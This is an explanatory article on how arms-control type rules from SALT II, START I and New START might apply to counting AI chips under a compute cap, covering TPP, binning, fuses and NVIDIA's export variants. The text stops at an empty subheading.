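# Type rules for AI chips: counting every unit at the maximum capability of its model

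## What is a type rule, and what would it mean for AI chips?

A type rule counts every weapon or device of a given type, under an agreed limit, as having the highest capability that any unit of that type has shown, even if a particular unit can do less. The usual model is SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear arms. Under its text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a missile counted as carrying MIRVs (several warheads, each with its own target) if its owner had flight-tested the type with two or more such warheads, even if the type had also flown with one.

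A limit on AI computing would raise a similar counting problem. Suppose two states agree to cap the total computing capability each may hold, and an inspector finds a warehouse of graphics cards. In January 2025 the US chip designer NVIDIA announced the RTX 5090 and a version for China, the RTX 5090D. According to TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025), the two cards have the same number of cores (21,760), clock speeds and memory (32 gigabytes), but the RTX 5090 can perform 3,352 trillion AI operations per second and the RTX 5090D 2,375 trillion. Both cards also use the same die, the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Uses Same GPU & Memory*. What computing capability should the inspector record for the RTX 5090D?

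The RTX 5090D is a limited variant, meaning a chip on sale with less capability than another product on the same die, in this case the RTX 5090. The as-shipped count puts it at 2,375, its capability when it leaves the maker. The full-type count, which a type rule would produce, puts it at 3,352, the capability of the RTX 5090. The restoration factor is the full type's capability divided by the variant's as-shipped capability, here about 1.41. 100 RTX 5090Ds take up as much of the cap as 71 RTX 5090s under the as-shipped count, and as much as 100 under the full-type count.

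No treaty limiting AI chips is in force. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss such agreements as a possibility and warn that many of the technologies for checking compliance have yet to be built or stress-tested. Nobody has seen a counting rule for chips in operation, so any claim about how one would work rests on older treaties, engineering and arithmetic.

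### What an AI accelerator does

A modern AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer repeatedly multiplies incoming data by the weights and adds up the results. The basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, is to multiply two numbers and add a third. The chip designer Qualcomm (2024) describes this operation as the core of AI workloads and defines TOPS, the common unit of speed, as trillions of operations per second.

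An AI accelerator is a chip that performs a very large number of these steps at the same time. Many accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images, but others are not derived from graphics chips. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is a convenient example because its specifications are public and several limited variants are based on it.

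Most people think of arithmetic speed when they compare accelerators, but memory also matters. A chip has to hold the weights it is working on and move them to the arithmetic circuits quickly enough to keep those circuits busy. NVIDIA lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so the chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. A job that requires a full read at every step therefore cannot run faster than about 42 steps per second, even with faster arithmetic.

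The remaining capability is the speed of the links between chips. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is more than one H100 can hold, so at least two chips have to share the work and exchange results. The H100's dedicated link, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 for its standard connection. Training a large model can require thousands of chips, and slow links leave them idle until data arrives.

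A maker can cut any one of these and leave the rest alone. NVIDIA cut the link speed in its first variants for China. Data Center Dynamics reported, in *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*, that the A800 was an A100, the H100's predecessor, with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and that the H800 was an H100 with its links cut by about half. (NVIDIA declined to give the exact differences between the H800 and the H100, so other changes are possible.) The later H20 had fewer working arithmetic units than the H100 but more memory. A treaty would therefore have to define "capability" as one of these quantities or an agreed combination of them before it could apply a type rule.

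### From one die to several products

A chip factory prints many copies of a design on a disc of silicon, cuts the disc into pieces called dies, and tests them. The maker then turns the dies into one or more products, each with its own model name, specification and price.

The H100 shows how far chips built from the same die can differ. Its die, the GH100, measures 814 square millimetres and carries 80 billion transistors. The complete die has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic (NVIDIA, 2022). The most powerful H100, made for the SXM5 socket, has 132 of them, and the version on a standard plug-in card (PCIe) has 114. Wccftech reported 78 for the H20 in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

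| Version | Arithmetic blocks | Share of the full die | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH100, complete design | 144 | 100% | – |
| H100 SXM5 | 132 | 92% | 80 GB |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 79% | 80 GB |
| H20 | 78 | 54% | 96 GB |

Even the best H100, then, has 12 of its 144 blocks switched off. NVIDIA does not explain why in its description, but chipmakers usually do this because of defects. Some blocks often fail on a die this large, and a maker that required all 144 to work would throw away a lot of expensive silicon. Promising 132 and switching off the rest is cheaper. The margin varies by generation. According to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture*, NVIDIA activated 432 of the 512 matrix-arithmetic cores on its Ampere die (the A100's generation) and 528 of 576 on its Hopper die (the H100's).

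Chipmakers also sort finished dies by how many blocks work, how fast they run and how much power they draw, and sell the weaker ones as lesser products. This practice, called binning, is old and routine, so switched-off blocks alone are not evidence of anything unusual.

A firmware cap, by contrast, holds a chip below what its circuits could do while leaving them intact. Firmware is the software built into a device. A driver, the program through which the host computer operates the device, can impose the same kind of cap. The RTX 5090D appears to be capped in one of these ways, though the public specifications do not settle it. Lilly, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks*, contrasted it with the earlier RTX 4090D, which had fewer cores than the card it came from. The RTX 5090D's core count and clock speeds match the full card's, so neither can account for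 its 29% drop in AI performance. That leaves a lock of some kind, in the firmware, in the driver or possibly in the silicon.

Here, products on the same die design belong to the same type, and the most capable of those products sets the count. If each product model were its own type, the RTX 5090D would still count at 2,375, and the rule would change nothing. If a type were a whole generation of chips, the rule would group dies of very different sizes. For the GH100, the count is set by the H100 with 132 blocks rather than the 144 blocks on the drawing, because a type rule counts only what some unit has shown.

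### Total processing performance

To add up unlike chips, a treaty would need a common measure of arithmetic speed. The most developed candidate comes from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that writes those controls, defines total processing performance, or TPP, as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets normally include this doubling already, so for most purposes TPP is the data-sheet speed times the bit length.

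Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle, and a chip can often do twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a maker from doubling a chip's rated performance by quoting the shorter format. If the formats still give different results, the highest result counts.

The definition also excludes speed gains from sparsity. Some chips can skip part of the work when a model's weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, which doubles the advertised speed for those models. TPP uses the speed for dense operations, where the chip does all the multiplications.

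For the H100 the calculation goes as follows. NVIDIA's specification table gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with an asterisk. In a footnote to the H100 data sheet NVIDIA explains that the starred figures include sparsity and are half as high without it. The dense figure is therefore 1,979, and

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

or about 15,800. At 16 bits the dense speed is half as high and the numbers are twice as long, so the result is the same. At 64 bits the chip reaches 67 trillion operations per second, which gives only 4,288 and drops out. Someone who missed the asterisk would arrive at about 31,700, double the correct value.

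The data sheet for the plug-in version of the H100 lists 3,026 trillion operations per second with sparsity, which implies 1,513 without it and a TPP of about 12,100. That is 24% below the SXM5 version's TPP, although the plug-in version has only 14% fewer blocks. Slower clocks presumably explain the rest of the gap, since the plug-in card draws at most 350 watts, compared with 700 for the SXM5. A full-type count would assign both versions a TPP of 15,832.

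The same calculation works for the two graphics cards if their advertised figures are for 4-bit operations with sparsity, which appears to be NVIDIA's convention for that generation. Halving the figures to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by four for the bit length, gives a TPP of about 6,700 for the RTX 5090 and 4,750 for the RTX 5090D. The RTX 5090D's TPP is just below the US limit of 4,800, which fits the remark in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* that the card sits at the very edge of the limit.

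TPP doesn't measure memory or links. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 4,992. An A800 that differs only in having slower links has the same TPP. The full-type count and the as-shipped count would therefore be the same for that chip unless the treaty measured links as well as TPP.

### Three kinds of limited chip

Export variants are chips that a maker deliberately limits so that it can sell them where the full product is forbidden. They share this purpose but are limited in different ways. NVIDIA slowed the links on the A800 and H800, supplied the H20 with far fewer active blocks, and restricted the RTX 5090D's AI arithmetic without changing its core count. The inactive blocks in an export variant may be defective or working. If demand for H20s exceeds the supply of defective dies, NVIDIA has to switch off working blocks.

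In firmware-capped chips, the circuits work but software limits their use. A company may add the cap to comply with an export rule or to sell the same hardware at two prices. The important questions for counting are whether an owner could lift the cap, how much skill that would take, and whether anyone else would notice.

Some binned chips are sold as lesser products because part of the die doesn't work or is too slow. A full-type count credits such a chip with capability it may never have had. Chip and missile counts differ most awkwardly here, because a missile of a tested type could, at least in principle, carry the warheads the treaty assigned to it.

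The categories overlap. An H20 is an export variant, and its die may also have defects that would have made it fail as an H100. A capped card may also have a few dead blocks. An inspector could run a test program on an H20 to confirm that 78 blocks respond, but the program would not show whether the other 66 are broken or switched off.

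## Why did SALT II count missiles by type, and what did later treaties do instead?

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not inspect each other's missiles as directly as an inspector can test a chip by running a program on it. Their satellites could photograph silos, and their ships and radars could track test flights, but neither country could look under the nose cone of the other's missiles to count the warheads. SALT II therefore counted missiles by type. Later treaties let inspectors check the warheads, and the two governments gradually changed how they counted.

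### What the rule counted

Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists two ceilings that President Ford and General Secretary Brezhnev agreed on for each side at Vladivostok in November 1974: 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, and 1,320 MIRV systems. The second ceiling mattered because MIRVs let a country add warheads without building more silos. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the American land-based force had about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, when the United States finished deploying its MIRVed Minuteman III. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

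SALT II kept the Vladivostok deal's ceiling of 1,320. Article V of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* applies it to launchers of MIRVed missiles, MIRVed ballistic missiles on aircraft, and heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Within that total, the treaty allowed at most 1,200 for MIRVed ballistic missiles of every kind and at most 820 for land-based ones. The Vladivostok deal had set no separate ceiling on land-based MIRVed missiles. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators in November 1977 that these missiles were the Soviet forces with the most potential to upset strategic stability (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978).

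The flight-test rule classified missiles, but Article V limited launchers, so the negotiators also needed a way to classify silos and submarine tubes by the missiles they held. They set this out in agreed statements, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the treaty. A silo that contained or fired a MIRVed missile counted as a launcher developed and tested for MIRVed missiles. If one launcher counted that way, so did every launcher of its type. All of them then counted toward the limit of 1,320, except those used only for testing and training.

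The two sides also listed the missile types already in the category when President Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, and gave the highest number of warheads each type had carried in a flight test.

| Missile (American name) | Owner | Base | Most warheads in a flight test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | Land | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | Submarine | 14 |
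| Trident C-4 | United States | Submarine | 7 |
| RS-16 (SS-17) | Soviet Union | Land | 4 |
| RS-18 (SS-19) | Soviet Union | Land | 6 |
| RS-20 (SS-18) | Soviet Union | Land | 10 |
| RSM-50 (SS-N-18) | Soviet Union | Submarine | 7 |

SALT II's MIRV rule put launchers in a category without adding up their warheads, so an RS-16 with four warheads and an RS-20 with ten each used one place under the limit. A full-type count of chips would go further than SALT II did because it would give each chip a number.

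Article IV(10) separately limited warhead numbers by barring each side from testing or deploying an existing land-based missile with more warheads than its type had already flown with. This rule alone would have allowed seven warheads on the Minuteman III. The United States had never deployed the missile with more than three, and it promised not to test or deploy it with more than that while the treaty lasted. The Soviet Union could watch the tests, but it had to trust the American promise for the missiles in silos.

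SALT II also had to define what made a missile a new type, because each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile. A missile was new if it differed from the existing ones in the number of its stages or the kind of propellant, or by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them). Taking warheads off a missile can easily cut its throw-weight by more than 5%. The negotiators therefore agreed, in a common understanding, that an existing missile flown or deployed with fewer warheads would not count as a new type, even if it was more than 5% lighter.

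### Why the negotiators settled on types

SALT I, the 1972 agreement, counted launchers but not missiles or warheads. The Congressional Research Service (1982) attributed this partly to what each side could monitor, and observed that the need for verification had come to shape the agreements themselves as well as how they were checked. SALT II went further by limiting a quality of the weapons as well as their quantity. The Service attributed this step partly to the treaty's counting rules and to planned differences in how weapons looked.

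Article XV left verification to "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites, radars and other equipment that a state can use without entering the other's territory, so there were no on-site inspections. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment, use deliberate concealment, or block the view of silos with shelters. A side could encrypt its telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test, only if this did not hinder verification.

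All this worked much better on tests than on deployed missiles, because satellite images showed only the silo door once a missile was inside. In a test flight, a MIRVed missile has to manoeuvre and release its warheads towards different points, and radars can follow them. The negotiators also stopped either side from practising with more warheads than a type had shown by simulating extra releases. In any test after 1 May 1979, the number of release manoeuvres could not exceed the maximum set for the type, whether or not a warhead came off each time.

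The Soviet side at first wanted something closer to a count of individual missiles. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, an American working paper based on the joint draft of 13 November 1975, shows both positions in brackets. The Soviet wording applied the ceiling to launchers containing missiles equipped with MIRVs. The American wording counted a missile if its booster belonged to a type that had flown even once with a MIRV system. According to a footnote, the Soviet delegation rejected the American paragraph on instructions from its government.

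Washington had also proposed a protocol that would have counted silos begun after 1 July 1970, and silos converted after 1 July 1973 in ways that let them take MIRVed missiles. If a side deployed a single MIRVed missile on one submarine, the protocol would have counted every launcher in that class of submarine. The Soviet delegation rejected the protocol too.

The Soviet definition was the more exact of the two because it would have counted only launchers that held MIRVed missiles. However, no one except the owner of the launchers could apply it.

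### The dispute over Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

By September 1976 Moscow had mostly accepted counting by type. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the Soviet negotiators would now count all SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers towards the 1,320 limit, but wanted a special arrangement for two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

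The two fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind that American analysts associated with the SS-19, which carried MIRVs. But the Soviet Union had put SS-19s in only some of them and SS-11s, an older missile without MIRVs, in the rest. American intelligence knew that both missiles were there but, as Iklé admitted, had no hard evidence of how many there were of each. The Soviet Union argued that most of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs, so counting the fields as MIRVed would attribute to it weapons it did not have. The United States relied on the launcher rule, which counted every silo of a type associated with a MIRVed missile as MIRVed.

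Both sides had a point. If the Soviet account of the mix was right, at least 91 of the 180 launchers held missiles without MIRVs, so counting by type overstated the number of MIRVed missiles in the fields by at least 91. All 180 would take up 22% of the final treaty's limit of 820 land-based MIRVed missiles. But an exception would have rested on a Soviet statement that no American could check. The silos already suited the SS-19, so crews could have replaced the SS-11s later, and satellite images might have shown little evidence of the change.

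A one-sentence common understanding in the treaty settled the matter by counting all the launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk towards Article V. The Soviet Union had given up its special case. It also had little reason to leave an SS-11 in any silo there, since each silo now counted in full whichever missile it held.

The negotiators tried to prevent this from happening again. If either side built, converted or significantly altered launchers after the treaty entered into force, those for MIRVed missiles had to look different from the outside than those for other missiles. The requirement did not apply to programmes already under way in June 1979. Where it did apply, a state could keep a launcher out of the MIRV count only by making it visibly different from launchers for MIRVed missiles.

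Iklé's memorandum went to Kissinger with a covering note by his adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who had expected the Soviets to stall on this technical issue because they linked it to limits on cruise missiles. So how much each side valued the counting rule depended partly on the other issues they were negotiating.

### A type rule for range

Whether a missile type has flown with MIRVs is a yes-or-no question, but range is continuous, as chip performance is. The negotiators therefore needed a different kind of rule for cruise missiles, the small pilotless aircraft that bombers can launch from a distance. They set a threshold of 600 kilometres. If one cruise missile could fly further, every missile of its type counted as long-range, and a single test flight beyond 600 kilometres was enough to prove that it could.

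SALT II defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out. Under this definition, an owner could not establish a shorter range by ending test flights early, for example by flying a missile with fuel for 2,000 kilometres only 500. The definition did not give the other side a way to measure range, however, since neither the outside of a cruise missile nor its test flights reliably show how far it can go.

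When a missile type counted as long-range, each heavy bomber of a type equipped for such missiles counted toward the limit of 1,320. A separate limit held each side to an average of 28 of these missiles per bomber. For that limit, every bomber counted as carrying the largest number that any bomber of its type could carry on one mission.

The threshold kept the arithmetic easy, but a small difference in range could decide whether a missile counted at all. Missiles with ranges of 610 and 2,500 kilometres had the same effect on the total, while a missile with a range of 590 kilometres had none. A cap on total computing capability could not work quite like that, because it would need a capability figure for each chip as well as a threshold for deciding which chips count.

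### How a unit could leave its type

The type rules counted every aircraft of a listed bomber type as a heavy bomber. The listed types were the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. Some aircraft of these types did other work, so without exceptions the rules would have counted some planes as heavy bombers even though they could not do that job.

A state that wanted an aircraft left out of the heavy bomber count generally had to give it a "functionally related observable difference", meaning a feature that the other side could see with its own satellites and that indicated the aircraft could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. An airframe built without a bomb bay might qualify, but a new coat of paint would not. The state could also take cooperative steps to make the difference easier to see.

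A looser standard applied to B-52s and other current heavy bombers that carried no long-range cruise missiles. They still counted toward the total for heavy bombers, but not toward the 1,320 if any external difference set them apart from the cruise missile carriers, even one that did not affect what the aircraft could do. The United States therefore added curved fairings to the wing roots of its B-52Gs with cruise missiles. The fairings made these aircraft identifiable in satellite images, but did not prevent the United States from putting cruise missiles on the other bombers.

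The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft in service as tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. In the treaty's common understandings, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, it agreed to give all 31 "functionally related observable differences" within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Even though the aircraft already served as tankers, Moscow had to alter them so that the Americans could see they were unable to act as bombers.

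The Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft that shared its basic design with the Tupolev-95 bomber, got easier terms. The parties agreed that in its current form it was a different type, without requiring visible proof that it could not serve as a bomber. They added in the same statement that the exemption set no precedent for future bomber types, so they evidently knew they were stretching the rule. They also excluded, by name and number, 177 old American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles because these were no longer operational and were partly dismantled.

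Under SALT II, a silo being converted for MIRVed missiles counted as soon as the work definitely showed its purpose. A weapon already in the count stayed there until its owner destroyed it, dismantled it, or completed a removal procedure that both sides had agreed on in a joint commission. If there was doubt, the higher count applied.

### How long SALT II lasted

The United States never ratified SALT II, so the treaty never entered into force and the six-month deadline for the Myasishchev tankers never began to run. According to Atomic Archive, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty on 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and later pledged that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did.

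Both governments nevertheless broadly kept to the numerical limits for years. President Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer consider itself bound by them. That November the US Air Force put its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles into service, which took the country past the ceiling of 1,320. The ceiling had held for more than seven years by then, and the treaty's expiry date of 31 December 1985 had passed.

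The two sides disagreed about what counted as a new type. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type of land-based missile, the SS-25, when each side could have only one. The Soviet Union replied that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the older SS-13. The dispute arose even though the definition set a precise threshold, a difference of more than 5% between two missiles, and did not require anyone to look inside a silo.

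### START I: a number for each type

The two governments signed START I in July 1991. In the US State Department's text, Article II gave each side seven years from entry into force to cut its deployed missiles and bombers to 1,600 and its warheads to 6,000. At most 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles.

Adding up warheads requires a figure for each missile. START I assigned a number of warheads to each missile type and counted every deployed missile of that type at that number, regardless of how many it carried. This rule, called attribution, is the closest treaty precedent for counting every chip at the maximum capability of its model.

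For existing types, the negotiators listed the numbers of warheads in a memorandum, and these were not always the highest numbers tested. The Minuteman III had flown with seven warheads but was listed with three, its largest deployed load. For new types, the count started from the largest number of warheads in any flight test of the type. This number included both the warheads that the missile released and the release manoeuvres it performed without releasing one.

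Most new types also had a minimum, which applied even if their owner had tested them with a light load. The calculation took 40% of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest warhead that the type had flown with, and rounded down. A new missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 300 kilograms would give

0.40 × 4,000 / 300 = 5.33,

so it would count as carrying at least five warheads even if it had only ever flown with one. SALT II's MIRV rule had counted what a type had shown, and this minimum added capacity that it had not. The equivalent for the H100 would be to credit it with some share of the 144 blocks in the complete design, whether or not any product had used them.

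By contrast, START I counted many heavy bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could. The United States could equip a heavy bomber for up to 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, but each of the first 150 such bombers counted as ten warheads. Those 150 could carry 3,000 missiles but added only 1,500 warheads to the total. The Soviet Union could equip each bomber for up to 16 missiles, and each of its first 180 counted as eight warheads. The number attributed to a weapon is negotiated, and it can be higher or lower than the number the weapon carries.

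### Downloading

Because each missile counted as carrying the fixed number of warheads attributed to its type, a side that took two of the three warheads off each Minuteman III did not lower its total. START I let each side reduce the number attributed to some existing types, a step known as downloading. Article III(5) allowed this under a long list of conditions.

Each side could take at most 1,250 warheads off its total in this way at any one time. The United States could download the Minuteman III and up to two other types, and those other types could account for at most 500 of the warheads. Reducing 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one each would have used 1,000 of the 1,250. The Soviet Union had a special provision for its RSM-50 submarine missile, under which each deployed missile used four of the allowance. This lowered the type's count from the seven listed in SALT II to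 three.

For types other than the Minuteman III, the number of warheads attributed to a single missile could fall by no more than four. Missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share a land base, and submarines carrying such missiles could not share an ocean. An inspector or a satellite analyst could therefore tell from a missile's location which number applied to it. In effect, the negotiators had divided a type into smaller groups without counting each missile individually.

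The strictest condition concerned the platform, the fitting in the missile's nose that holds the warheads. A platform with three mounts can take three warheads again after some are removed. For every downloaded Minuteman III, the United States had to destroy the old platform and fit a new one. For other types, the same rule applied only if the number of warheads attributed to each missile fell by three or four. To reverse a reduction that large, a country would have had to make new platforms for every missile.

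Several provisions prevented the sides from reversing these reductions. Neither side could raise an attribution once it was set, or test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its attribution. If a side downloaded a land-based missile other than the Minuteman III, it could not then introduce a new land-based missile with a higher attribution than the downloaded one. Heavy land-based missiles, the largest class, could not be downloaded at all. Their sublimits were 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads, or ten warheads per missile.

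START I also let inspectors check, under Article XI(6), that a deployed missile held no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it. Having only three warheads on a missile with an attribution of eight did not violate the treaty, but the missile still counted as eight.

### New START: counting what was there

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dropped attribution for ballistic missiles. Under the rules in *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, each warhead actually mounted on a deployed missile counted towards a ceiling of 1,550. A launcher counted as deployed only if it contained a missile, whereas START I had treated a deployed launcher as containing one. For example, once the United States finished reducing its Minuteman III missiles to a single warhead each in 2014, each deployed Minuteman III counted as one warhead.

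| Counting rule | 100 Minuteman IIIs carrying one warhead each |
|---|---|
| SALT II | 100 launchers in the MIRV category |
| Highest number in a flight test | 700 warheads |
| START I, original attribution | 300 warheads |
| START I, after full downloading with new platforms | 100 warheads |
| New START | 100 warheads |

Some fixed rules survived. Test launchers, silo training launchers and launchers at space launch sites counted as non-deployed whether or not they held a missile. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Bombers did not normally carry nuclear weapons, so an actual count would have been close to zero.

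For missiles, the actual count depended on inspection. When a team arrived at a missile base, the hosts told it how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors chose one missile, the hosts exposed its front end, and the inspectors counted the objects on it, which were covered to hide the warheads' design. Inspectors could make at most ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, including bomber bases.

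A sample of that size is much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. Suppose a state had put extra warheads on 20% of its missiles and inspectors made ten independent random picks. The chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only 5% of the missiles had extra warheads, the chance would fall to about 40%. Satellites and data exchanges would improve those odds, but a unit count always leaves some chance of missing a violation.

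Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the single five-year extension its terms allowed. For most of the treaty's last six years, inspectors could not check the count of actual warheads. Losing inspections would have affected a count by type less, because silos and submarines were still visible by satellite.

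### What decided between types and units

Inspection explains much of this history. SALT II provided no way to look inside a missile and counted by type, while New START allowed inspectors to do so and counted warheads. START I is an exception, because it counted by type even though its inspectors could already count the warheads on a deployed missile.

The platform rule suggests that the negotiators also worried about warheads that could be added later. An inspector may find one warhead on a missile today, but if the missile has two empty mounts and the warheads for them are in storage nearby, it could carry three next month. Analysts call the number of warheads that a side could put back its upload potential. Semenov (2021) bases the figure on the maximum load of the deployed missiles, the number of launchers and the number of warheads of the right type in the stockpile. If 400 missiles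 carry one warhead each and have room for three, they could take 800 more. If only 500 suitable warheads are in storage, the upload potential is 500.

START I limited this gap by capping the reductions it would recognise and by requiring new platforms for the deeper ones. New START had neither rule, so a side could remove warheads, keep the old platforms and claim the full reduction at once. Counting by unit was therefore possible even though reductions could be reversed quickly, at least for two governments that had inspected each other for years. They had also agreed to a ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which limited the number of places where warheads could be put back.

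The Congressional Research Service explicitly linked counting rules to monitoring, but the role of reversal is inferred from START I's conditions. All three treaties were between the same two nuclear powers, so they are weak evidence for a general law.

The first test looks easier for a limited chip than it was for a missile in 1979, because an inspector with access can run a program and measure what the chip does. The second test depends on what the maker did to the chip. Reversing a deep START I reduction required new parts, and reversing a New START reduction required a crew and some stored warheads. Removing a firmware cap might be faster than reversing either reduction, while a block with a manufacturing defect may never work.

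## Can circuits that were switched off or left out be restored?

The case for a full-type count is stronger if someone could restore a limited chip's missing capability. When the limit is in the hardware rather than in software, that depends on whether the maker built a circuit and permanently switched it off or left a part out.

### How a die becomes a lesser product

The process starts with a design that has more units than any product will need. The GH100, the H100's die, has 144 arithmetic blocks, arranged in eight clusters of nine pairs each. It also has 60 megabytes of cache, a small, fast memory on the die itself, and connections for six stacks of memory. The H100 for the SXM5 socket uses 66 of the 72 pairs, five of the six memory stacks and 50 of the 60 megabytes of cache.

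Suppose each pair of blocks has a 2% chance of a defect, independently of the others (an invented figure, since makers keep the real ones secret). About 23% of dies would then have all 72 pairs working (0.98⁷²), while over 99% would have at least the 66 that an H100 needs. The average die would have one or two bad pairs, but NVIDIA switches off six, so on these assumptions most of the disabled blocks in a typical H100 would work.

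The next stage is the factory testing that binning relies on. Spheron, a cloud computing company, says in its guide *NVIDIA H100 Specs* that a die that cannot run 132 blocks reliably can still become the plug-in version of the H100. NVIDIA lists that version with "7 or 8" clusters, so two cards of the same model can have different blocks switched off. Testing does not change the die, and the maker could still turn on any working unit at this stage.

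The maker then usually fixes its choice with fuses, which are microscopic elements on the die that a pulse of current alters permanently. Whenever the chip starts, it reads the fuses and keeps the marked units off. The units themselves are unchanged, so any that worked in the factory would probably still work.

Neither the owner nor the maker can undo a blown fuse with software, though the maker can leave the fuse intact on the next batch. Specialised laboratories can cut and add individual connections on a finished chip, as engineers do when they debug prototypes. A state with such a laboratory might conceivably restore a few chips this way, but restoring thousands of large accelerators without ruining them seems far-fetched. All this assumes that nothing else on the chip can override the fuse. If firmware can override it, the limit is only as strong as the protection on the firmware.

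Makers can use fuses to limit the links between chips too, because the circuits that drive the links are on the die. They can also slow the links in firmware or leave out some of the wiring on the circuit board. An owner might get around missing wiring with a new board if the circuits on the die still work. A data sheet that lists only a lower link speed doesn't show which method the maker used.

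Memory is easier to leave out because most of it is separate from the die. In the H100, the memory stacks sit next to the die inside a sealed package, connected to it by very fine wiring. Adding a sixth stack later would mean taking the package apart and rebuilding it, which would require an advanced packaging plant and might destroy the chip. On graphics cards, the memory chips are soldered to the circuit board around the processor, where a skilled repair shop can replace them. But adding a chip to an empty place does nothing if the maker has also disabled the memory channel that would connect it to the die.

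### What NVIDIA changed in its variants for China

NVIDIA publishes some specifications of its China variants but rarely explains how it limits these chips. Each restoration factor in the table applies to the measure in the last column.

| Variant | Full product | Main reductions | Known method | Restoration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links: 400 GB/s, down from 600 | Not disclosed | 1.5 (links) |
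| H800, plug-in card | H100, plug-in card | Links: 400 GB/s, down from 600; 64-bit arithmetic | Not disclosed | 1.5 (links) |
| H20 | H100 SXM5 | Blocks: 78, down from 132; TPP: 2,368, down from 15,832 | Not disclosed | 6.7 (TPP) |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | Cores: 14,592, down from 16,384 | Fewer active cores | 1.12 (cores) |
| RTX 5090D V2 | RTX 5090 | Memory: 24 GB, down from 32 | Four channels disabled, four memory chips left out | 1.33 (memory) |

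The figure for the A800's link speed comes from a Chinese distributor's specification. Clarke reported in *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* that NVIDIA told Reuters nobody could program the chip to exceed the US limit. If that is true, the limit is either in the hardware or in firmware that owners cannot change, but NVIDIA did not say which.

Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's servers, lists two ways the H800 differs from the H100. Its links are slower, and so is its 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI mostly does not. Few descriptions mention the second reduction. The plug-in H800 performs 0.8 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 26 trillion for the plug-in H100 in Spheron's table. The two cards are equally fast at 8 bits, so they have the same TPP.

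The H800's link speed is weak evidence that NVIDIA switched off whole links instead of slowing all of them. According to Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, the GH100 has 18 links, which together carry 900 gigabytes per second, or 50 each. Eight of these links would carry exactly the H800's 400 gigabytes per second, but slower links could add up to the same figure.

Public specifications can also be wrong. Lenovo Press lists the plug-in H800 with 18,432 general-purpose cores, which would require all 144 blocks, and 528 matrix cores, which would require 132. The card's listed arithmetic speeds match those of the plug-in H100, which has 114 blocks. These figures cannot all describe the same card, so anyone applying a treaty that relied on published data sheets would have to choose between them.

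#### The H20's second limit

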